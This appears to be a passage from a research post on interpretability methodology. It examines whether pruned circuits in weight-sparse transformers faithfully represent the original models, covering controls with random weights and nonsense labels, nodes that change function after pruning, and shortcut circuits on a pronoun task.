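How much the omission matters depends on what we want the circuit to explain. It is probably true of both the pruned and original models that head 7 moves the name's gender to the end of the prompt. The claim that head 7 finds the name by averaging values that are zero everywhere else is true of the pruned model but, at best, incomplete for the original. Weight-sparse models are supposed to provide this second kind of description.

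Comparing attention patterns is still a useful test, because it takes only one run of each model and examines an intermediate step that the task loss doesn't measure. A commenter on Drori's post called the demonstration that nodes and attention patterns behave differently after pruning "very crisp". But a pattern only determines how much each token's value counts, so comparing patterns alone can't show whether two heads deliver the same information. The test is much more informative when we compare the values too.

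### The experiment that would decide it

The most direct check is to run the original model on the pronoun prompts with every node active, replace head 7's attention weights with equal ones, and measure the task loss. If the loss barely changed, the original model wouldn't depend on its attention pattern for this task, and leaving the pattern out of the circuit would be a minor simplification. If the loss rose sharply, the circuit would be omitting something the original model depends on.

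A rise in the loss could mean either that the averaged output was too weak or that it was misleading. To tell which, we could multiply the averaged output by 6.65, which restores the strength it had under focused attention in the example. If the values respond only to names, the output returns to −6.65 and the model recovers. If they also respond to "beach", the output becomes +6.65 and the model predicts "she" with high confidence. It would also be best to average only the two value nodes in the circuit, because the head's other value channels share the same attention pattern and the model may use it there for something else.

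Changing the prompts would provide a second test. In "when leo ran to the beach with mia,", the two names cancel out under uniform attention, so the pruned circuit should give "he" and "she" equal probability. If the original model gives "he" a much higher probability, it can't be predicting the pronoun by averaging.

In the closest precedent, Gao and colleagues fixed a query in the string circuit at a constant value in the original model and found that the loss hardly rose. Drori doesn't report an equivalent experiment for the pronoun head, and nobody else appears to have published one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later studied Drori's models, but they measured the effects of single weights in the MLP blocks and didn't test attention patterns. The experiment should be easy to run, since Drori's code is public and the models have only two layers. Another user has posted a separately trained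 model on Hugging Face, *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, with the same width and sparsity as the model whose circuits Drori explained, so the experiment could extend to that model too.

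## Nonsense labels and random weights: what a mask can build

A direct way to test how much a mask search can create is to run it on a task that the original model can't do. If the search still returns a small circuit with low task loss, small size and low loss are poor evidence that a model does a task. Drori ran this control in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* by changing two words of the pronoun task.

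### A task the model never learned

In the nonsense version, the correct next word is "is" for sentences with a male name and "when" for sentences with a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is" and "when rita went to the woods, when". The search learns a new mask for the same trained weights. The loss again covers the whole vocabulary, so the two target words also have to score higher than "he" and "she".

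The search needed about 30 nodes to reach a task loss below 0.05, while the ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 for a similar loss. Drori doesn't give the original model's loss on the nonsense task, but it must be very high, since children's stories don't contain sentences like these. If the original model gave the target word a probability of one in a thousand, its loss would be 6.9, more than a hundred times the pruned model's.

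A mask can produce new behaviour without changing any weights because much of what a network computes cancels out. Suppose that after a female name, one node adds 3 to the logit of "when", another subtracts 3 from it, and others add 8 to the logit of "she". The original model predicts "she", but if a mask keeps only the first of these nodes, the model predicts "when". A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar results with another method of decomposing networks, argued that ablating many nodes of a large network can yield "basically any end result you want with very few nodes", because the search can select which cancellations to break.

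Drori finds the difference in size somewhat reassuring, with some reason. If a mask could build every behaviour equally easily, the two circuits would be about the same size. The circuit for the real task has a third as many nodes, which suggests that training gave the model short routes from names to pronouns and that the mask uses them. But the nonsense circuit, at 30 nodes, is still small enough to draw and explain. Someone who saw only that circuit and its task loss could easily conclude that the model has learned to follow girls' names with "when".

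Circuit size also means little unless the control uses the same settings. With mean ablation, the real pronoun task needed around 100 nodes, more than three times as many as the nonsense task with zero ablation.

The nonsense task keeps the division between male and female names, so the mask only has to connect a distinction the model already makes to two new words. A stricter control would keep "he" and "she" but divide the names arbitrarily, for example with "he" after Leo, Peter, Mia, Kim and Lily and "she" after Samuel, Jose, Alex, Rita and Maria. Of the 252 ways to assign "he" to five of the ten names, only two are the real division or its exact reverse, and Drori doesn't report trying any of the others.

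### Counting the masks

A rough count shows why the search has so many options. The figures below assume a model with 10,000 nodes and a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens, round numbers chosen for illustration. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a choice among 1,024 options takes 10 bits.

| Choice | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 30 nodes out of 10,000 | 291 |
| 10 nodes out of 10,000 | 111 |
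| 2 output words out of 4,000 | 24 |
| One of two classes for each of ten names | 10 |

Even a ten-node mask involves far more choice than it takes to specify the task.

The number of masks limits how many labellings a search can fit. Each mask gives one set of answers, so 32 masks (5 bits) can produce at most 32 of the 1,024 possible labellings of the names. A search that small would have at best a 3% chance of fitting a labelling picked at random, so success would be impressive. With 111 bits, there are about 2¹⁰¹ times as many masks as labellings, so the count no longer rules out fitting every labelling.

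However, this doesn't prove that every labelling is achievable. Most masks break the path from the name to the answer, and a huge number of masks can give identical outputs. If every node in the model responded identically to all five male names, and identically to all five female names, no mask could separate Leo from Peter. Only 4 of the 1,024 labellings would be possible, however many masks there were. Even if a suitable mask exists, gradient descent might not find it. The labellings a search can produce therefore depend on the signals the weights already compute, and finding out which ones it can produce takes an experiment.

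Researchers can try every mask on a tiny network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them got every answer right. In further experiments they counted explanations, each a working circuit plus a consistent reading of its neurons as logic gates. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

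A larger search space therefore meant many more working circuits, at least in these toy networks. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A language model has to do many things with the same weights, so it may allow fewer alternative explanations than a network that only computes XOR. But it also has thousands of times as many nodes, and Méloux and colleagues found no sign that the problem of multiple explanations disappears in a larger network that classifies handwritten digits.

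### Masks on networks that nobody trained

Drori was worried partly because earlier work had used masks to solve vision tasks in networks with random weights. Two papers from 2019 fit this description.

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, started with small image classifiers whose weights were at their random initial values. Such a network gets about 10% of handwritten digits right, which is chance with ten classes. They froze the weights, gave each one a switch, and used gradient descent to adjust only the probability that each switch was on. They also tried replacing each random weight with a constant of the same sign, and scaling up the remaining weights to make up for those switched off.

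| Test accuracy | Mask on random weights | Mask with both additions | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), six convolutional layers | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

Choosing which random weights to keep worked almost as well as learning the weights. Zhou and colleagues summarized this as "masking is training". Most of the improvement on the photographs came from the scaling, which raised accuracy to 76.3% without the constants. Layernorm could help a pruned transformer in a similar way.

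In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) extended this to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. They gave every weight a score, kept the top-scoring 30% in each layer, and trained only the scores, using a surrogate gradient much like the one in Gao and colleagues' mask search. In a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million weights that classified 73.3% of the images correctly. A trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, is equally accurate, though a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%.

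Their explanation is also a counting argument. Let q be the tiny probability that a given random subnetwork happens to work well, and S the number of subnetworks. The chance that none of them works is roughly

(1 − q)^S.

If q is one in a trillion and S is ten trillion, this is about 1 in 22,000. The formula treats overlapping subnetworks as independent, so it gives intuition rather than a proof, but the experiments fit it. Accuracy was best when the mask kept 30% to 70% of the weights, and the number of possible masks is largest at 50%. Widening the network while keeping the subnetwork the same size also helped, because there were more weights to choose from.

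The vision results show that selecting among fixed weights can replace training, but their masks were far larger than a circuit of ten or thirty nodes. Choosing 30% of Wide ResNet-50's 69 million weights takes about 61 million bits, compared with 291 bits for choosing the 30 nodes. Ramanujan and colleagues also found that accuracy was worst when the mask kept nearly everything or nearly nothing, and a circuit keeps nearly nothing. However, sorting ten names into two groups is much easier than recognising photographs, so a much smaller mask may be enough. The vision results make the worry about small circuits reasonable, but only a control on a transformer can show how serious it is.

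### The lottery ticket objection

One reader asked in the comments on Drori's post whether the results with random weights were just the lottery ticket hypothesis. This idea, from Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, also concerns good subnetworks inside random networks. Their procedure, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, has four steps:

1. Train a network from random initial weights.
2. Set the weights that end up smallest to zero.
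3. Return the remaining weights to their initial random values.
4. Train the remaining weights again, with the others fixed at zero.

The resulting networks matched the full one even with 95% to 99.5% of the weights gone. They are the "winning tickets".

The reply pointed out that lottery tickets are trained in the last step, while the weights in the vision results are never trained, and the commenter accepted the correction. A winning ticket is a subnetwork that *learns* well, and it may perform badly until it is trained. The vision results show that a mask alone can produce a behaviour, which the existence of winning tickets doesn't imply.

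The same commenter also argued that a circuit in a trained model isn't meaningless just because a random model contains one that does the same job, and this argument still holds after the correction. In the commenter's analogy, you can learn about a screw's purpose by looking at it, even though you would eventually find a usable screw by searching through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal.

How much we should infer from finding a small circuit depends on how often the search finds one when the original model doesn't use one. A control, such as a model with random weights, is meant to estimate that rate. Suppose the search always finds a ten-node circuit when the original model uses one. If it also finds one in 5% of models that don't, then finding one favours the faithful explanation by 20 to 1. If it finds one in 80% of those models, the ratio is only 1.25 to 1.

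### Random weights in language models

In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) learned masks over the neurons of BERT, an early language model from Google, for three tasks: labelling parts of speech, working out which words in a sentence depend on which, and finding names of people, places and organisations. To test these masks, they repeated the search after randomly resetting BERT's layers, and again after also resetting the embeddings.

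| Score | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependencies between words | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The search also trained a classifier on top of the masked network, so the scores on random networks are not due to the mask alone. For dependencies and names, the trained layers clearly contribute something that a mask can't produce from random ones. For parts of speech, they add only about six points, because the word itself is usually enough to identify its part of speech.

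The pronoun task has the same weakness as the part-of-speech task. Its answer depends only on which of ten names appears in the prompt, and the name's embedding could supply that even if every later layer were random. Even random embeddings might be enough, since each name would still have its own list of numbers. A random-weights control would be more informative for the indirect-object and question-mark tasks, where word order matters.

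Cao and colleagues also found that the weights that survived masking in trained BERT were concentrated in particular layers, earliest for parts of speech and latest for names. When the layers were random, the surviving weights were spread evenly. The location of a circuit's nodes could therefore help distinguish learned structure from a lucky selection, at least in models with more layers than Drori's two.

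*Break It Down* (2023), which looks for subnetworks that perform parts of a larger task, also trains its masks on randomly initialized models. The paper explains that if this worked equally well, the subnetworks' behaviour could not be attributed to anything the base model had learned.

More recent work has tried to make such controls routine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper cites similar false discoveries in random neural networks for most kinds of interpretability method, including circuit searches. In its own test, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT far better than chance, but at no layer did they do significantly better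 than on the same layer of 100 randomly reset copies of the model.

The paper proposes a test that works for circuits as well. Run the method once on the real model and B times on control models, and compute

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

A small p means that the real result would be surprising if it came from the same source as the controls. For circuits, the score could be the number of nodes needed for a given task loss, with fewer being better. Drori's comparison has a single nonsense task, so B is 1 and p can't be lower than 0.5. (The formula ignores the size of the difference, although a factor of three is more informative than a small one.) With twenty arbitrary labellings that all needed more than ten nodes, p would be 1/21, or about 0.048.

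Controls also need repeating for each model. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a random-weights control to test its method for discovering features, which are small groups of channels with a recognisable meaning. None of 175 features passed the discovery threshold in random versions of two language models, but 11 did in a random version of a third, Mistral 7B.

### What passing each control would show

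For weight-sparse transformers, the natural controls change either the labels or the weights. Each control search should have the same target task loss and the same amount of tuning as the original search, and the comparison should be between circuit sizes. Checking whether the control reaches a low loss isn't enough, because the nonsense task also reached one.

| Control | What changes | What a much larger circuit in the control would show |
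|---|---|---|
| Nonsense labels | The correct answers | The model has a short route from these inputs to these answers in particular |
| Random weights | Every nonzero weight | The circuit depends on something the model learned in training |
| Shuffled weights | The places of the trained weights within each matrix | The circuit depends on which nodes the weights connect, and not only on how many weights there are and how strong they are |

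The random network should have as many zero weights as the trained one. Otherwise the mask would have far more connections to choose from, and it could find a circuit too easily for the comparison to be fair. Shuffling the trained weights keeps the number of zeros the same. A more limited shuffle could move only the nonzero weights among the existing connections, which would keep those connections in place and test only their strengths.

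Of these controls, Drori reports only the nonsense labels, for one task and one choice of words. The result is a partial pass, since the control circuit was three times as large but still small.

A circuit that fails this test could still be faithful. If a task is so easy that ten nodes of a random network can do it, the trained model may well use its ten-node circuit, but the circuit's size and task loss are not evidence that it does.

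Passing all three controls wouldn't prove that a circuit is faithful either, because they test whether the circuit depends on learned structure, not whether the original model uses that structure for the task. In the earlier made-up example, training produced the latest-noun nodes, so a random or shuffled network would probably have no equally small substitute, and fitting arbitrary labels would probably take a larger circuit. The latest-noun circuit could therefore pass all three controls and still be a shortcut.

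## The question-mark task: nodes that change function after pruning

To check whether the original model uses a circuit's nodes the way the pruned model does, we can record those nodes with the rest of the network switched on, then off. Drori compares three nodes this way in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. The clearest case comes from the circuit for the replication's third task, choosing between a question mark and a period.

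### Which sentences the task includes

Story sentences stay in the task only if the dense model's predictions pass the 30% and 80% cutoffs described earlier. If the model gives the question mark a probability of 40% and the period 20% at the end of a question, the sentence passes the first cutoff but fails the second, because the question mark has 67% (40/60) of their combined probability.

The filter therefore favours sentences whose wording makes the final mark easy to predict. "You want that key?" is a question, but a model given only the words would probably predict a period, so the filter would drop it. A simple rule about word order can do well on the remaining sentences, whether or not the original model uses such a rule.

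### How the pruned model recognises a question

The first node that separates questions from statements is an output of an attention head in layer 1. It combines two things:

1. A value node is positive on the question words "why", "are", "do" and "can", and negative on pronouns.
2. A query node is always positive, and the matching key node gets smaller, roughly, with each position in the sentence. Their product sets the attention, so the head attends more to earlier words.

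The output is therefore positive when a question word comes before a pronoun and negative when the pronoun comes first. In an invented example, the value node is +4 on question words, −4 on pronouns and 0 on everything else. Each word gets half as much attention as the one before it, so the first four get about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%.

| Sentence | Head's output |
|---|---|
| "do you want the key" | 2 − 1 = +1 |
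| "you do want the key" | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| "why do you want that key" | 2 + 1 − 0.5 = +2.5 |
| "that is why I want the key" | 0.5 − 0.25 = +0.25 |

The first two sentences contain the same words, so equal attention would give 0 for both. This circuit needs its attention pattern, and the mask kept the query and key nodes.

The last sentence, one of Drori's own examples, is a statement, but its output is slightly positive because "why" comes before "I". Later nodes would have to treat +0.25 as too weak to count as a question, or the value node might respond to the opening "that" as a pronoun, which would make the output clearly negative. Drori suspects his explanation is missing parts, because the key node's activation only roughly declines with position.

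Later in the circuit, the MLP block of layer 1 writes to node 1455. In the pruned model, this node is negative on questions and close to zero otherwise. Its connection to the question mark's logit is also negative, so a negative activation raises that logit. For example, an activation of −3 and a connection weight of −2 would add 6 to the logit.

### The same node in the original model

In the whole network, node 1455's activation on the last token of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question, so Drori concludes that the node can't be helping the model choose the right mark.

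This conclusion is quite strong because node 1455 is in layer 1, the last layer, so only the final normalization and the logits come after it. Apart from its small share in the normalization, the node can affect the answer only through its activation multiplied by fixed weights. If the activation is the same for questions and statements, that product can't favour the correct mark. The original model must distinguish questions from statements through other nodes, if it does so at all.

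Drori shows the activations side by side but doesn't give a figure for how well they predict the answer. He also doesn't report how many of the circuit's other nodes keep their function, so we can't tell from one changed node how much of the circuit is wrong. But node 1455 writes the circuit's answer to the logits, so an error there matters more than an error in a minor node.

### Two nodes from the indirect-object circuits

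Drori found two similar cases in circuits for the indirect-object task, where the pronoun has to match the first name. The circuit he explains for this task also uses attention that favours early words, so the first name has more influence than the second.

Node 244 is an attention output in layer 1. In the pruned model, its activation on the last token is positive only when the first name is female, and the node then suppresses "him". In the original model, the last-token activation doesn't depend on the first name. This is nearly as strong as the evidence against faithfulness from node 1455, though one more MLP block follows node 244 and could combine its activation with other signals.

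In both the original and the pruned model, node 1651 in layer 0 is close to zero on everything except names. It is positive on male names in the original model, but negative on female names after pruning. Drori writes that the node "acquires a different meaning after pruning".

That may overstate the change. In both models, the node is higher on male names than on female ones. If its values for male and female names are +1 and 0 in the original, and 0 and −1 after pruning, the difference is 1 in both. A later node that takes a weighted sum would still receive the gender signal, shifted by the same amount for every name. The change would matter more to a neuron that maps negative inputs to zero, because it could pass on the original's signal but lose the pruned model's. So node 1651 is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than the other two.

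### How removing other nodes changes this one

Before any nonlinear step, a node's activation is a weighted sum of its inputs, and the mask removes most of those terms. The numbers below are invented, but they reproduce what Drori saw in both indirect-object nodes.

| Node and prompt | Input the mask keeps | Input the mask removes | Original model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1651, female name | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
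| 1651, male name | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 244, first name female | +3 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| 244, first name male | −3 | +3 | 0 | −3 |

For node 1651, the missing input is +1 on every name, so losing it lowers both values equally. For node 244, the missing input cancels the gender signal, so the signal appears only after pruning. If the missing input for node 244 were −5 and +5, the original activations would be −2 and +2, and pruning would reverse the node's sign.

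The limit on active values can have a similar effect. Drori's models keep only the largest quarter of the values at many locations, so an activation too weak to be kept in the original model might be kept once the mask has removed stronger ones.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that keeping only a subset of components moves a model far from its normal operating conditions, and that the distance doesn't depend on whether the subset is the real circuit. A changed activation is therefore a reason to investigate, which should be manageable in a weight-sparse model because each node has only a few incoming connections. We can list the inputs that the mask removed and restore them one at a time until node 244 stops tracking the first name. Geng and colleagues similarly restored signals from the intact model, but to correct the ranking of whole circuits rather than to explain single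 nodes.

Parts can also change function in models not trained to be sparse. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons and left all 26 attention heads of its indirect-object circuit in place. Accuracy on the task fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, and the average logit difference went from 2.94 in favour of the right name to 2.48 in favour of the wrong one. The heads that normally copy the right name now favoured the wrong one. One of them put 65% of its attention on the wrong name and 5% on the right one, so it apparently still copied names, but its input directed its attention to the wrong one.

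This small study used one random seed and did not search for a circuit. Its description of the pruning is also inconsistent. According to the methods section, pruning removed the neurons with the smallest weights, but the explanation of the result depends on removing those with the largest. The study still shows that heads with unchanged weights can reverse their effect when other parts of the network are removed.

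### Comparing nodes systematically

Drori's comparison could become a routine test for every node in a circuit:

1. Run the original and pruned models on the same prompts, and record the node's activation at the position where the circuit uses it.
2. In each model, find the single cutoff on the activation that best separates the two answers, and check its accuracy on new prompts.
3. In the original model, with every node on, copy the node's activation from a question into a run on a statement, and measure whether the question mark becomes more likely.

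With equal numbers of questions and statements, an uninformative node scores about 50% in the second step. A node that scores 98% in the pruned model and 52% in the original has changed function. Comparing accuracy is better than comparing raw values because harmless shifts in the values don't affect accuracy. For example, the table's values for node 1651 separate male from female names perfectly in both models, using a cutoff of +0.5 in the original and −0.5 after pruning.

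The third step matters because a node can carry the right information without affecting the answer, for example if the neuron that receives it is already off for another reason. It also helps to copy the activation from one question to another, which should change very little. Causal scrubbing likewise requires that swapping two activations of a node doesn't hurt performance if they supposedly mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues ran a related check on their circuits by forcing every node to take one of only two values. The circuits still worked on some tasks but not on others.

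We can also test the connections between nodes. In addition to scoring faithfulness and completeness, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) ablates the circuit's nodes in one layer and averages the fractional drop in the activations of later nodes. This works only for activations that can't be negative. Node 244's sign carries information, so a version for weight-sparse models would have to measure the absolute change.

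A circuit could pass all these node tests and still be a shortcut. The latest-noun circuit from the earlier made-up example would pass, because its nodes track the latest noun in both models and changing them affects the verb. It is wrong because it leaves out other nodes, and finding those requires other prompts or further ablations.

### Overlap with the most important nodes

Testing nodes one at a time is slow, so a single score for the whole circuit would be convenient. Drori tried one such score, overlap, which is the share of the original model's 20 most important nodes that the circuit contains. His circuits all scored poorly, but even a low overlap could be far above chance, since ten nodes chosen at random from 10,000 would include only 0.02 top-20 nodes on average.

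Drori himself objects to the ranking, because he suspects many of the important nodes missing from his circuits work like a constant bias.

Suppose a node outputs 5 on every task prompt, and a later neuron works properly only when it receives that 5. Zero ablation breaks the neuron on every prompt, so the node looks important even though it carries no information about the answer. Mean ablation can have the same effect. If the node averages 1 over the pretraining text, replacing 5 with 1 may also break the neuron. This could explain why Drori found such nodes with both kinds of ablation.

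*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that ablating a component can do damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried, while spoofing passes false information to the rest of the network through the replacement value. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. In the example, that constant is 5, and the node's importance drops to zero.

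They compared the methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using whole attention heads and MLP blocks. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the rest of the damage from those two methods to spoofing. Single nodes in Drori's models are much smaller, so these percentages may not apply to them, but the results support his suspicion that the ranking partly measures the wrong thing.

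Ranking the nodes again with the best constants would make the overlap score fairer, but it would still compare only which nodes are in the circuit, not what they do. For example, node 1455 classifies questions in the circuit. If it were important in the original model for an unrelated reason, it would still raise the circuit's score.

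## The indirect-object task: a shortcut the full model does not take

A quick way to detect a shortcut circuit is to find prompts on which its output differs from the original model's, like the longer prompt in the made-up subject–verb example. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports such a test on the indirect-object task. The mask search used only prompts whose two names differ in gender, and many of the resulting circuits output the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender.

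### Two rules that agree on every pruning prompt

After "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", to match Leo. A circuit could get this right by matching the pronoun to the gender of the first name, which is the good rule, or by a shortcut, choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name.

| First name | Second name | Good rule (correct) | Bad rule | In the pruning set? |
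|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo (male) | Mia (female) | him | him | Yes |
| Rita (female) | Alex (male) | her | her | Yes |
| Leo (male) | Alex (male) | him | her | No |
| Rita (female) | Mia (female) | her | him | No |

Five male and five female names make 90 ordered pairs of different people, and 50 of those pairs have opposite genders. The two rules agree on all 50 and disagree on the other 40. The task loss on the pruning prompts therefore can't favour either rule. Only the penalty per node could, and it isn't obvious that either rule needs fewer nodes, since both need attention that favours one name.

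### A hundred searches

Drori used a single model for this experiment. With every node active, it correctly completes 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender prompts. He ran the mask search 100 times on the opposite-gender prompts, changing only the random starting mask and the order of the data, and kept the 77 runs that reached a task loss below 0.15. For the circuit from each of these runs, he measured the average probability of the correct pronoun, with "him" and "her" as the only options.

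On the kind of prompt used for pruning, a loss below 0.15 guarantees an average probability above 86%. On same-gender prompts, the circuits' behavior varies widely, and the histogram has a large spike at zero. Drori doesn't say how many circuits are in the spike, but he writes that pruning often finds only the bad circuit.

A circuit that broke down on unfamiliar prompts would probably guess and score about 50%. These circuits score near zero because they confidently choose the wrong pronoun almost every time, as the bad rule predicts. If the original model followed the bad rule, it would also score near zero on same-gender prompts, but it scores 81%, so something outside these circuits must be producing its answers.

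The second name might still have some influence in the original model. Suppose the first name adds *a* to the logit difference in favour of its own gender, and the second name adds *b* in favour of the opposite gender. The correct pronoun is then ahead by *a* + *b* on opposite-gender prompts and by *a* − *b* on same-gender ones. If we treat 89% and 81% as the probabilities on typical prompts,

a + b = ln(0.89 / 0.11) ≈ 2.09

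a − b = ln(0.81 / 0.19) ≈ 1.45

so *a* is about 1.77 and *b* about 0.32. On this rough estimate, the first name matters more than five times as much as the second. A mask that removed the first name's contribution and raised *b* to 4.6 would score 99% on opposite-gender prompts and 1% on same-gender ones. The bad circuit could therefore consist of nodes that have a small effect in the original model, and it would still be a shortcut circuit because it presents a minor influence as the whole method.

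Drori concludes that the original model must use the good circuit. The model could instead use the bad rule when the genders differ and the good rule when they match, but this seems unlikely, since it would have to compare the two genders before choosing a rule, which takes more computation than always following the first name. We could test this by stopping the last token from attending to the second name in both layers of the original model. In "mia urged", the last token comes immediately after the second name, so no token in between can pass on information about Mia. If the model still chose the right pronoun on opposite-gender prompts, it would have to be using the first name.

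### Different seeds, different rules

The variation between runs is a separate problem from the bad circuits themselves. If every run had found the bad rule, testing one circuit on same-gender prompts would expose the error. But runs with the same settings and similarly low losses can find circuits that behave in opposite ways on new prompts, so a researcher who ran the search once could reach either conclusion about the model, depending on the random seed. Choosing the smallest circuit from many runs, as Gao and colleagues did, wouldn't necessarily help, because the smallest circuit could follow either rule.

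Repeating the search is a useful check if we also test the circuits on new prompts. If 40% of runs found the bad rule and the rest found the good one, we would have a 72% chance of seeing a disagreement among three runs. A disagreement shows that at least one circuit misrepresents the original model, but the circuits could also all agree and be wrong.

All 100 runs also shared the same search settings, which Drori had tuned once for this model and task. He points out that these settings might favour circuits that generalize badly. The 77 circuits are therefore not 77 independent tests of the method, and the share that follow the bad rule might be quite different with other settings. This matters most for comparisons, such as Drori's repeat of the experiment with the original model's normalization scales. A better design would tune the search ten times and run ten seeds with each set of tuned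 settings. Still, even one circuit that follows the bad rule and has a low task loss shows that a low task loss doesn't rule out the bad rule.

### A wider set of prompts

The problem may lie in the prompts rather than the pruning method, because any method that learned only from these 50 pairs of names and their correct pronouns would have trouble telling the two rules apart.

Adding same-gender prompts would solve this particular problem, and it wouldn't take many. Suppose a fraction *s* of the prompts are same-gender, and a circuit follows the bad rule with the same confidence *q* everywhere. It gives the correct pronoun a probability of *q* on opposite-gender prompts and 1 − *q* on same-gender ones, so its task loss is

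L = −(1 − s) ln q − s ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest when *q* = 1 − *s*. At *s* = 3.5%, this minimum is about 0.15, so no such circuit can reach the target once more than about one prompt in thirty is same-gender. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, the bad rule does no better than guessing.

However, a wider set rules out only the shortcuts that its prompts expose, and someone has to think of those prompts. Even with all four gender combinations, "match the first name" and "match the name after *when*" always give the same answer. They differ on "mia saw that when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where the first rule gives "her" and the second gives "him". On a prompt like this, we should compare the circuit with the original model rather than with correct English.

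Prompts can also vary in ways that don't follow an obvious rule. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for the same task, using different sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues argue that it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for a task, since there are countless possible templates. They also tried sparse training but found no strong evidence that it solves the problem.

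Their conclusion depends on treating circuits with different edges as different mechanisms, which isn't always right. But it suggests that a circuit found with one template may not describe the model's behaviour on another, so each new template needs its own test.

Another approach is to look for circuits that stay the same when the prompts change slightly. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change a circuit unpredictably, and offers a procedure that works with any search method and guarantees some stability against changes to the dataset. In tests on image models and GPT-2, its circuits were smaller and worked better on unfamiliar data. This could reduce the variation between circuits, but stability alone wouldn't rule out the bad rule. If we replace some opposite-gender prompts with others of the same kind, the two rules still give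 the same answers on all of them, so a circuit that follows the bad rule could be stable too.

### Matching the original model instead of the right answer

The search could also aim to reproduce the original model's probabilities instead of the correct pronoun, by replacing the task loss with the KL divergence between the original and pruned models' outputs. The original gets 11% of the opposite-gender prompts wrong, and on those prompts the KL divergence would favor reproducing its errors, which the task loss penalizes.

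On opposite-gender prompts alone, this might or might not rule out the bad rule. If the original model gave the correct pronoun a probability of 89% on every prompt, a bad circuit could match it perfectly. But the original's confidence probably varies with the first name. Suppose it gives the correct pronoun 98% for half of the first names and 80% for the other half. A circuit that ignores the first name can do no better than output 89% every time, for an average KL divergence of about 0.047. With a penalty of 0.001 per node, the search would accept up to 47 extra nodes to remove that error. Small differences in the original's confidence could therefore lead the search to use the first name, but only if they are large enough to outweigh the penalty for the extra nodes.

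Some evidence suggests that the choice of loss matters in practice. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* compares the two losses for Edge Pruning, a method that learns a mask over edges. The table gives results for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and a docstring task, in which the model fills in variable names in the documentation of a Python function. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

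| Task and loss | Lowest overlap between two seeds | Average number of edges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, correct answer | 6.4% | 320 | 98.7% |
| Indirect objects, matching the model | 34.0% | 499 | 97.0% |
| Docstrings, correct answer | 10.9% | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Docstrings, matching the model | 34.4% | 3,428 | 88.3% |

Matching the model's output gives larger circuits that vary much less between seeds. The paper suggests that the extra stability comes from edges that preserve the model's whole output distribution, including the probabilities of words unrelated to the task. If so, some of the extra edges don't help explain how the model does the task. The greater overlap is encouraging but not decisive evidence of faithfulness, since a search can consistently find an unfaithful circuit. Nobody appears to have repeated Drori's 100 searches with this loss.

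Its biggest advantage may be that it needs no correct answers, so a researcher could include same-gender prompts, ungrammatical sentences or ordinary stories. Using a loss that matches the original on a wide set of prompts would rule out any circuit that gives clearly different outputs on those prompts, but not one that reaches the same outputs through different steps. For example, the pruned model with node 244 follows the first name, as the good rule requires, although that node doesn't track the first name in the original.

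### Many circuits for one task

The variation between seeds might also arise because the model has several ways of doing the task. Different searches could then find different ones, and all of them could be real. Two 2026 papers, both co-authored by Jingcheng Niu, examine this possibility and reach nearly opposite conclusions.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* deliberately searches for circuits with as little in common as possible. It uses the standard indirect-object task, in which the answer is a name: "Friends Jason and Dustin found a necklace at the office. Dustin gave it to" should continue with "Jason". The search learns a mask over the edges of GPT-2 small, with an added penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two of the circuits it found, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, always choose the right name. Removing either one from the model reduces accuracy to about 46%, slightly below chance.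 Yet they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. (Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.)

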